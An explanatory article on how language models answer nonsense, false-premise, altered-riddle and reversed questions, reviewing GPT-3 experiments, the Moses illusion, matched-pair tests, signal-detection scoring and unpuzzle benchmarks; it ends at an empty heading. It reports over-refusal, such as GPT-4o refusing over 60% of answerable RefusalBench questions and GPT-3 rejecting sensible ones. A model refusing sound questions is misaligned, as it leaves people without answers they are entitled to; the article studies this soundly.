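# How language models answer nonsensical, false-premise and reversed questions

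## Broken questions and what a good reply to them is

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes its replies piece by piece. People use these models largely to answer questions, but some questions have no answer as they stand. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked OpenAI's model GPT-3, "When was the Golden Gate Bridge transported for the second time across Egypt?" The model gave the date as October 2016. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), published in The Economist, includes this exchange and several others like it. Nobody has ever moved the bridge across Egypt, but the reply has the same form as an answer to an ordinary "when" question.

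This is a pattern-matched answer, one that fits a familiar question similar to the one asked but not the question itself. Models also give such answers to sound questions, so objecting to the question is not always the right remedy.

### Five cases

A nonsense question, such as "How much does red weigh?", has no possible answer because its terms do not fit together. A good reply says that colours have no weight. It may also include a guess at what the asker meant (perhaps a tin of red paint), as long as the guess is clearly labelled.

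A false-premise question is coherent but rests on a false assumption. Someone who asks "Who was president of the United States in 1700?" assumes that the country existed by then. A good reply corrects the assumption and gives the nearest useful fact, in this case that George Washington became the first president in 1789. Any reply that points out the flaw counts as a rejection, even without the correction, though the correction is usually what helps the asker.

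Other questions are familiar puzzles with a detail changed. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the puzzle is changed so that the bat costs $1, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that still replies "5 cents" has answered the original puzzle. The altered version is a sound question, meaning that its presuppositions hold and it has an answer, and a good reply works out that answer from the question as written.

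Swapping the roles in a question has less predictable effects, and the right reply depends on what the swap produces. José Raúl Capablanca took the world chess title from Emanuel Lasker in 1921. If someone asks when Lasker took it from Capablanca, the names and the year are easy to recall, but a good reply points out that Capablanca was the one who took the title. Other swaps leave a question sound. The answer is no both to "Does the Gettysburg Address quote the Iliad?" and to "Does the Iliad quote the Gettysburg Address?" Still other swaps produce nonsense. Hofstadter and Bender also asked GPT-3 when Egypt had crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it replied with October 13, 2017.

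The last case is a true fact asked in reverse. A model may correctly state that gold has atomic number 79, and a user may then ask which element has atomic number 79. The question is sound, so the good reply is "gold". Models trained on "A is B" sometimes fail to recall A when asked about B, a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

Several of these questions are sound, so a model cannot do well on all of them by objecting more often. Treating a sound question as flawed is a false rejection. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gave models questions with source text and introduced one of six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that the facts could not settle. Models were supposed to answer if the flaw was slight, and to decline and name the kind of flaw if it was serious.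 In the single-document version, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. A test with only flawed questions would not have revealed these false rejections. GPT-4o was also much weaker at naming the kind of flaw than at declining, with an accuracy of 54.1%.

One safeguard is the matched pair: two questions alike in wording and form, differing only in the detail that changes the right answer.

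### Presupposition and accommodation

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. "When did she stop smoking?" presupposes that she smoked. The negative statement "She did not stop smoking" also suggests that she smoked. Replying "in March" or "she hasn't yet" accepts the presupposition. To reject it, the person replying has to say that she never smoked, rather than answer the question as asked.

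Listeners usually accept a speaker's presuppositions without comment so that the conversation can go on. Linguists and philosophers call this accommodation. If a colleague says she is late because she had to drive her sister to the airport, nobody stops her to check that she has a sister. Accommodation is a sensible default because most of what speakers take for granted is true.

Where an error appears in a sentence also affects whether readers notice it. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) describes an experiment by Baker and Wagner (1987) that used sentences such as one about bloodletting with rats in place of leeches. Readers missed the error more often when it was in a subordinate clause, as an aside about how doctors drew the blood, than when it was the main statement. They tend to read a subordinate clause as background they already share with the writer, and check it less.

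### How models learn to reply

GPT-3 and its successors first learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. The model gives every possible token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To write a reply, the model repeats this prediction, adding one token at a time. Truth affects training only so far as it affects what people write. Nonsense questions are presumably rare in the training text, and an answer usually follows a question.

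Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant through post-training, in which the model learns from example answers and from rewards for replies that people or automatic graders prefer. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes OpenAI as saying that it used a dataset labelled by about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early case. Post-training can make a model more likely to go along with a false premise if the examples favour helpful-looking answers, or more likely to object if they favour corrections.

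### Early tests on GPT-3

*Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020) describes how software engineer Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3 in July 2020, before most people had access to it. He began every session with OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which contained five ordinary questions with correct answers. GPT-3 did well on trivia, but it also answered that the sun has one eye, that a blade of grass has one eye, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did.

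On the false-premise questions, it named William Penn as president of the United States in 1700 and Queen Elizabeth I as president in 1600. Lacker noticed that these were good guesses in a sense, since each person held power around that date over some territory connected with the later United States. Pattern matching should produce answers much like these, naming whoever in the period was closest to being a president.

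Lacker warned that his prompt included no nonsense questions and that a different prompt could change the results drastically. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon supplied a prompt describing a conversation with a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. It included two examples of nonsense. Arram Sabeti tested the idea at greater length in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. With Cammarata's prompt, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked how many bonks are in a quoit, though the token "yo" had a probability of only 36%, against 17.5% for "A". When Sabeti typed the "A" himself, the completed answer was that a quoit has two bonks.

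Sabeti gave GPT-3 a longer prompt with six nonsense examples, and it rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The one nonsense question it accepted asked for the volume of a square. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", which Sabeti traced to his prompt, where both questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed the problem.

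He then rewrote some of the prompt's nonsense examples as sensible questions. GPT-3 rejected six of these eight rewrites, including questions about why Hawaii has so many rainbows and where people learn to play piano. The total of 29 out of 36 excludes these rewrites. But GPT-3 answered all five sensible lookalikes of nonsense questions that were not in the prompt. For example, it rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has but correctly said that a chicken has two. The prompt seems to have helped GPT-3 distinguish some sensible questions from nonsense, but also led it to crudely associate certain words with "yo be real".

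Hofstadter and Bender's examples appeared two years later and restarted the argument. GPT-3 answered that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a violin breaks into four parts when a jelly bean lands on it. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. The LessWrong user rictic replied with *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* (2022). rictic told a version of GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real", then flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense. rictic reported that GPT-3 reliably told the two apart, with no retries.

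That is good evidence against the claim that GPT-3 could not separate sense from nonsense at all, but weaker evidence about what GPT-3 did without the announcement. A commenter on the post explained why, with admittedly rough numbers. Suppose a question in ordinary text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and the announcement raises that to 1 in 3. To become 80% confident that a question is nonsense, a reader who starts at 1 in 3 needs evidence 8 times as likely to come from a nonsense question as from a sensible one. A reader who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely. An odd combination of words might be enough in the first case, but the second probably requires some understanding of the subject.

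Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added a third permitted reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that the model could not answer. GPT-3 said "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and when he asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It said it did not know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Based on a very small sample, Davis judged that it sorted the three categories better than chance, but not reliably.

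The people writing the questions can make mistakes too. Hofstadter and Bender's list includes a question about the world record for walking across the English Channel, but commenters pointed out that an asylum seeker had walked most or all of the way through the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

These results all come from old models. According to another comment on rictic's post, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, already handled Hofstadter's examples without a special prompt. Newer benchmarks test current models on nonsense directly.

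### The Moses illusion

People also answer broken questions. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson warned volunteers that some questions would have something wrong with them, then asked, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. The psychologist Lisa Fazio, writing in The Conversation, says 80% missed the error. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) gives 52.3% for the same study, averaged over four questions of this type, so the higher figure is probably for Moses alone. When participants instead judged statements as true or false, with the wrong name at the front, the rate fell to 26.5%. When Nixon replaced Moses, participants no longer missed the error.

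The evidence reviewed in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) favours partial matching as the explanation for why people miss the wrong name. People compare a question with what they remember and accept it when enough of it fits. Moses, another biblical patriarch, fits well enough, but Nixon does not. The evidence counts against accommodation, the idea that people notice the wrong name and politely let it pass. If they did, they should find it easier to report errors than to answer the gist of a question. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit (1991), they made more mistakes and took longer when reporting errors. Nor did people skip the wrong word, since they spent at least as long reading it when they missed the error as when they caught it. Studying the correct facts beforehand did not help them catch more errors.

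Speckmann and Unkelbach later included "can't say" among the answer choices, but participants still gave answers that overlooked the error, like "two", to 49% of the flawed questions. Paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

The human error depends on the wrong word being a close substitute for the right one, whereas GPT-3 in 2020 also answered questions in which nothing came close to fitting. Still, one human result is directly relevant to attempts to make models more critical. Kamas and colleagues had participants first study the relevant facts with one word in capitals. After studying "NOAH took two animals", people fell for 24% of the flawed questions, compared with 33% when "TWO" was in capitals. But capitalizing the name had made them more likely to call any question flawed. They also rejected more of the sound questions, and a measure combining correct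 and false rejections showed no significant difference in how well they told the two kinds apart.

More time helps people somewhat. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, asked 100 people to answer within five seconds while holding a pattern in memory, and then again without a time limit. Accuracy on flawed questions rose from 20.4% to 35.9%, while accuracy on the sound versions was about 90% both times. Even under time pressure, people who missed the flaw were less confident in their answers than they were on sound questions, which suggests they had registered some part of the mismatch.

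## How to tell a pattern-matched answer from one that follows from the question

Suppose someone asks a model when Lasker took the world chess title from Capablanca, and it answers 1921. The model may have matched the question to the familiar one about when Capablanca beat Lasker. It may have learned the wrong winner, or treated the swapped names as a slip and answered what the asker probably meant. Or post-training may have made it reluctant to contradict people. Each of these would produce the same reply, so one wrong answer does not show pattern matching.

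One right answer is also weak evidence that a model worked from the question. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. The car has to be at the car wash, but all four chat assistants tried by the person who first posted the question said to walk. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model could also get this right without taking the car into account, by favouring "drive" in questions of this kind. To find out what an answer depends on, researchers have to change the question in a controlled way and see whether the answer changes as it should.

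### Matched pairs

The simplest controlled change is to edit one detail of a question, which produces a matched pair. For the car-wash question, the second version asks about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, so the right answer is to walk rather than drive. A model that always prefers walking, or always prefers driving, gives the same answer to both questions and gets exactly one right. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) applied this logic to riddles from which they had removed the trick.

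Li and colleagues built a set of 100 such pairs, called CORE-100. In one pair, the only edit replaces a couch with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a scenario stayed in the set only if at least four agreed on the best action. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Otherwise, a difference in length or phrasing could explain a change in the answer. In the researchers' earlier, larger set, only 4 of 100 audited pairs met the CORE-100 standard.

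The score for a pair is S = p_A − p_R, where p_A is how often the model chooses the more demanding action (such as driving) when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that action after the edit removes the requirement. S is 1 for a model that always switches correctly and 0 for any model that ignores the requirement, including one that always says "drive". Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00, the best of ten models, but its p_R was 0.18, and counting both versions moved it to fourth place.

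Matched pairs rule out a fixed preference, topic and format as explanations, but they don't show why a model failed to switch its answer. It may have lacked a fact that only one version required. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by crossing two tools with two situations. Its questions ask whether to use a humidifier or an industrial dehumidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. All four questions draw on the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the room needs, so none is harder merely because it involves a rarer fact.

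A model could also pass a matched pair just by associating the edited word with the right answer. Testing many different pairs makes this explanation less likely but cannot rule it out.

### Varying a cue, the wording or the sample

Another method keeps the right answer fixed and varies a cue that should not affect it. The right answer to the car-wash question is "drive" at both 10 metres and 10 kilometres. If the model's answer depends on the need for the car, its preference for driving should stay about the same at every distance. If it depends on distance instead, the preference should vary much as it does for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to walk or drive. Li and colleagues ran this comparison at 14 distances.

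The method can reveal an influence that right-or-wrong scoring would hide, since a model may say "drive" every time while giving "walk" a higher probability as the distance shrinks. Measuring this change requires the probabilities the model gives to each answer, which researchers can compute exactly for models they can download. A sloping curve shows that the cue has some influence on the answer, but the model may also be taking the hidden requirement into account.

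Adding a hint needs a similar control. If a model improves after reading that "the couch is far too heavy to carry", the extra clause may have helped just by mentioning the couch again. Li and colleagues therefore tried an irrelevant clause of matching length and position, which said that the couch had a light gray fabric cover. The irrelevant clauses made almost no difference, so the improvement from the real hints came from their content.

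Models usually pick each token partly at random, so one reply may be a fluke. Resampling, which means asking the identical question several times, helps check for this. Rewording changes the question's form but keeps its meaning, so if an error disappears after rewording, the form was at least part of the cause.

Reversing the question is a particularly useful rewording. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice, and most said "yes" less often than they should have. The researchers then asked whether using it was a mistake, so that "no" meant going ahead. A model that is cautious about acting should lean towards "yes" on the reversed question, whereas one that just favours the word "no" will seem reckless. Of the 16 models tested this way, 4 had seemed cautious mostly because they favoured "no". The other 12 remained cautious after the researchers accounted for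 this preference.

An error that survives resampling and rewording is stable, but a model that has learned a false fact makes stable errors too.

### Asking about the premise separately

Researchers can check whether a model is ignorant of a fact by asking it directly whether the premise is true. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, did this in German, using the positions that four German parties took before the 2024 European elections. A loaded question might ask whether voters had discovered that a party favoured a policy it actually opposed. Two direct questions then asked whether it was true that the party favoured the policy, and whether it was true that it did not. The researchers put each direct question to the model three times, giving six answers per fact.

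The direct question is needed in two forms, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the first kind correctly but only 63.6% of the second. It seems to have tended to agree, so either form alone would have given a misleading picture of what it knew.

When GPT-4o got all six direct answers right, it rejected the false premise in all three replies to the loaded question in about 53% of cases. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the rest. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the model reproduces a human habit of avoiding open disagreement. They may be right, and the tendency to agree supports their explanation. But pattern matching would produce the same failures if a question about what voters had discovered resembled ordinary questions in which the discovery was real, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

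Asking directly about a premise also draws the model's attention to it. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can judge the premise when prompted, but not whether that judgement affected its original reply. Direct answers can also be nearly useless. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five small models on CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which have a false presupposition. When asked whether each question's premises held, Qwen2.5-7B said that nearly all of them did, giving sound questions an average score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84.

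### Comparing a detector with the words alone

Some researchers instead train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether a question is flawed. If the probe succeeds, the model may be representing the flaw, or the probe may only be picking up differences in wording between flawed and sound questions, which the internal activity also reflects.

To measure how well the words alone separate broken questions from sound ones, the researcher trains a second classifier as a baseline. It sees only which words each question contains, not their order, and has no access to the model. Researchers usually score both classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen broken question as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

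In Wagner's results, probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on SelfAware, a set whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. A classifier using only the questions' words scored 0.87. On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, comparable probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 and the word-only classifier scored 0.59. The probes scored lower on CREPE, but vocabulary can explain far less of that result.

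If a probe beats the baseline, individual words can't be the whole explanation for its score, but phrases or word order still could be. Testing the probe on a different kind of question helps address this. Wagner's probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so they had picked up something the two sets share, though only a modest amount of it.

Test designers can run the same check on their own questions. Dong and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the text of their questions did no better than chance on new situations with unfamiliar tools. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models used as graders, describes a test in which the question templates happened to rotate in step with the right and wrong answers, so the template alone gave away the correct answer every time. It recommends reporting the score of a method that always gives the same answer before reporting any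 model's results.

### Scoring rejections and false rejections together

A model that rejects every question gets a perfect score on a test that contains only broken questions. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests models on claims about where a photograph was taken, gives the similar example of a model that always answers no and is therefore right about every false claim. Adding sound questions and reporting one overall accuracy only partly solves this problem. Dong and colleagues compared two models on When2Call, a test of deciding when to use a software tool. The models' balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of case) were 0.65 and 0.64, but one model rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most questions, including many where it should not have.

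Accuracy depends on both a model's sensitivity and its criterion, which signal detection theory measures separately. In this theory, each question gives the model some amount of evidence that something is wrong with the question, and the model rejects it when that evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence for broken and sound questions lies, and the criterion is the position of the threshold.

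Let H be the rejection rate on broken questions and F the false rejection rate on sound ones. Sensitivity is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z is the inverse normal function. It converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A model that rejects both kinds of question equally often has a d' of 0, however often that is. The criterion is c = −½(z(H) + z(F)), and a negative value means a model that rejects readily. Both formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for broken and sound questions.

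Take two invented models. Model A rejects 95% of broken questions and 40% of sound ones. Model B rejects 80% and 5%.

| | Broken questions rejected (H) | Sound questions rejected (F) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 1.645 + 0.253 ≈ 1.90 |
| Model B | 80% | 5% | 0.842 + 1.645 ≈ 2.49 |

A would score higher than B on a test with only broken questions, but B is better at telling broken questions from sound ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) estimates that about 13% of the questions people ask chatbots have a false presupposition. With that mix, A would correctly choose whether to answer or reject about 65% of questions (0.13 × 0.95 + 0.87 × 0.60), and B about 93% (0.13 × 0.80 + 0.87 × 0.95). A would do better than B only if more than 70% of questions were broken.

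B could match A's 95% by lowering its threshold. With its d' unchanged, it would then reject 20% of sound questions, half of A's rate. Its overall figure would fall from 93% to about 82%, because sound questions are much more common. The change could still be worthwhile, because these percentages count every mistake equally, and going along with a false belief about a medicine may be much worse than an unnecessary objection.

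In these terms, the capital letters in the Moses experiment shifted people's criterion without raising their sensitivity, as Kamas and colleagues concluded.

If a model rejects every broken question, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A standard correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied to people guessing whether they were chatting with an AI, adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. A model that rejects 100 out of 100 then gets 100.5/101, or 0.995. This makes z(H) finite, but researchers still learn little about rejection from a test that every model passes perfectly. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), every model had a hit rate of 1.00, so all the differences in d' came from false alarms. Dong and colleagues warn that c depends on the particular examples in a benchmark, so values from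 different benchmarks are not comparable.

### Grading the replies

These rates depend on which replies are counted as rejections. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of false premises in conversations about images, graders counted a reply as a correction if it called the premise incorrect or clearly repaired it. Lachenmaier and colleagues used a third category, "imprecise", for replies that neither accepted nor rejected the premise. It included 20.5% of GPT-4o's replies and 48.1% of Llama-3-8B's.

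Replies that flag the problem and then answer anyway are especially hard to classify. BullshitBench, a set of nonsense questions by Peter Gostev, grades replies as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense. In *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, the pseudonymous blogger Ashita Orbis searched about 3,200 replies graded as accepted nonsense for telltale phrases, and found that roughly 6% explicitly noted something wrong, though this kind of search gives only a rough figure. One reply, from Gemini 2.0 Flash, included a note that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, then built a scoring system around it. That reply may well mislead a reader, so a low grade is reasonable, but the grade does not mean that the model missed the problem.

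Wang and colleagues scored replies to broken questions from 1 to 5. A reply gets a 5 if it identifies the false claim and explains why it is false, and a 3 if it only expresses doubt. They scored replies to sound questions on a matching scale, where a 5 means the reply answers without needless scepticism. This method gives equal weight to missing a false claim and doubting a sound question, and it gives credit for partial corrections. It does not check whether answers to sound questions are correct, so a fluent wrong answer can still get a 5.

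A model's correction can also be wrong. Wagner used an automatic check to compare Llama-3.1-8B's explicit objections to false premises with the corrections in CREPE, and only 53% passed. Some of the rest were confident errors, and others were probably good corrections worded differently.

Most large tests now use models as graders. On 360 replies from FPCO-Dialog, two people from the research team agreed at a kappa of 0.859, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the two model graders was almost as high, at 0.832 to 0.855. But the model graders agreed with each other at 0.960, so they may share some mistakes, and a second model grader is probably less of a safeguard than it seems. Nonsense is harder to grade. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports that BullshitBench's three model graders agree roughly 80% of the time, and Orbis found that they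 were not unanimous on 30% of replies.

The information a grading model is given can matter more than which model it is. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade replies to matched pairs of questions, each with an original and an edited version. When its instructions described the hidden requirement from the original version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited version as wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it made no errors in 480 cases. Using the same instructions for both versions would therefore have produced false evidence that models over-apply the requirement. Graders also sometimes refuse to grade. In JudgeSense, one model declined a quarter of the items in one task while another declined none, and rewording the instructions could change whether a grader replied.

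Some questions have two defensible answers. In one riddle used by Fascendini and colleagues, three girls share an umbrella without getting wet. The traditional explanation is that it was not raining, but a large umbrella would also explain it. The researchers had planned to accept only the standard answers, then found that others sometimes made sense too. Accepting those raised people's accuracy on the original riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues dropped every scenario in which both actions remained acceptable before testing any model. That makes the scores easier to interpret but leaves out the kind of ambiguous question that people often ask.

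## Altered riddles and puzzles

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the listener has to explain how. The traditional answer is that Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still mentions the horse is answering the original riddle rather than the altered one.

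Well-known riddles are useful for this kind of test because models have probably seen them and their answers many times in training. Removing the trick makes the usual answer wrong or unnecessary, but it also makes the question easier. If a model solves the original riddle but fails the altered one, the failure is unlikely to be due to a lack of ability.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and rewrote each one so that a literal reading was enough to answer it. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. Another original is "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk), which they changed to "What do you call a fly with wings?" (a fly). They put all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, asking for one definitive answer and a one-sentence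 explanation. They also had 100 people at Princeton University write down answers to three real riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit.

The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. The models relied on a trick, such as a pun or an unusual meaning, in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. People gave a non-literal explanation for only 11.6% of altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

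The models could have done well on the real riddles just by remembering the answers. To check this, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo.

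The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to answer that riddle correctly and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. For a model that would otherwise get an altered riddle right half the time, this lowers the chance to about 43%. The effect is modest but hard to explain without memory, since a generally better model should do better on both versions.

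The table shows how many of the real riddles each model reproduced almost exactly, and its accuracy on both versions.

| Model | Riddles reproduced | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
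| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Memorizing a riddle does not have to make a model get the altered version wrong, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got more than twice as many altered riddles right. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average score on altered riddles would be about 46%.

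It is unclear why Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the other models. The researchers report that no replies used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. But they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If those settings allowed Gemini 3.1 Pro some hidden reasoning, that might explain part of its lead, although Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran on default settings and did much worse.

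Some altered riddles also allow two readings. A cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday could still have a horse named Sunday. The researchers accepted this answer, so a model could get credit for the familiar trick on this riddle. The models still did worse on the altered riddles when only the standard answers counted.

### Puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 97 well-known logic and maths puzzles, and called the simplified versions "unpuzzles". One of the originals has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

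Chameleons that start in colour groups of 13, 15 and 17 cannot all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be 0, so two of the starting counts would have to differ by a multiple of 3. But the starting counts differ by 2, 2 and 4.

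The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it used an argument about remainders from the original puzzle and never mentioned the pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro tried a similar argument, made mistakes and answered no.

All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, and o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%. OpenAI's o3 did best on the unpuzzles but still fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. The researchers also read the models' solutions to look for material from the original puzzles. About 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers contained some, and 22 of those repeated the original solution almost exactly.

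The dataset is good evidence that models can fail on simplified puzzles, but these rates probably overstate how often they do so in general. People writing unpuzzles were told to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another edit if the models did not.

To find out whether the models could solve the easy problems at all, the researchers moved 64 of them to a new setting and kept the logic the same. The chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. Again, the two equal groups can pair off. The results for six of the nine models in this test were:

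| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better in the new setting, which suggests that the familiar wording caused some of the errors. It may not have caused all of them, since o1 lost 27 points on the unpuzzles and regained only 9 there. On these 64 questions, o3 did no worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals.

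The comparison also has a bias. The researchers had a model rewrite each unpuzzle and discarded any rewrite that the same model could not solve, which may have favoured easier wordings. Some of the gains are also small. On 64 questions, o3's 5-point gain is only about three more correct answers. GPT-4o's 19-point gain, or about twelve answers, is firmer evidence.

*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a hobbyist project, had already gathered many puzzles of this kind. cpldcpu started the public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2024, and other users contributed examples. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five dead people, and pulling a lever would send it towards a living person instead. In another, Schrödinger's cat is already dead when it goes into the box. In a third, based on the bat-and-ball puzzle, someone steals both items, and the question is what they paid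 for the ball.

Some of the changes make a puzzle impossible rather than easy, so a model that has learned only to expect easy answers will fail on these too. One prompt asks how to measure exactly 20 minutes with two ropes that each take an hour to burn, but burn unevenly. There is no clear way to do it, yet cpldcpu reports that most models offer a solution. The collection's notes, in a version from January 2025, describe typical mistakes but give no scores. According to the notes, models had improved steadily, especially since o1 introduced reasoning before the reply.

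### Whether extended reasoning helps

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it replies, solved 59.7% of them, and GPT-4o, which does not, solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o did not, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 did not. The gap was smaller between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 58.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 48.3%. But each comparison is between two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner test would run the same model with reasoning on and off.

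The researchers also tried to make the right answers clear. They reworded puzzles when a model gave a logically valid answer they had not intended, and they turned 43 open-ended puzzles into questions with a limited set of answers. One of these describes a dog that crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The puzzle originally asked how the dog did it, but the new version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. A frozen river is a familiar solution to this kind of riddle, but it does not fit a hot day. These changes make unfair marking a less likely explanation for the low scores, although the researchers refined the wordings by trying them on the models they were testing.

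The four reasoning models (o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored 13 to 31 points lower on the unpuzzles than on the originals, and the other six models scored 29 to 62 points lower. Reasoning gives a model more chances to use the changed detail, but the old solution can also appear in the reasoning, as it did when o1 worked on the chameleon puzzle.

These results do not cover the strongest current models. The newest models in the riddle experiment date from early 2026 and, according to the researchers, ran without extended reasoning, while o3 dates from April 2025. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the altered riddles suggest that the best models of late 2026 make these mistakes less often when they reason first, but none of these studies tested this.

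### Medical and ethical cases

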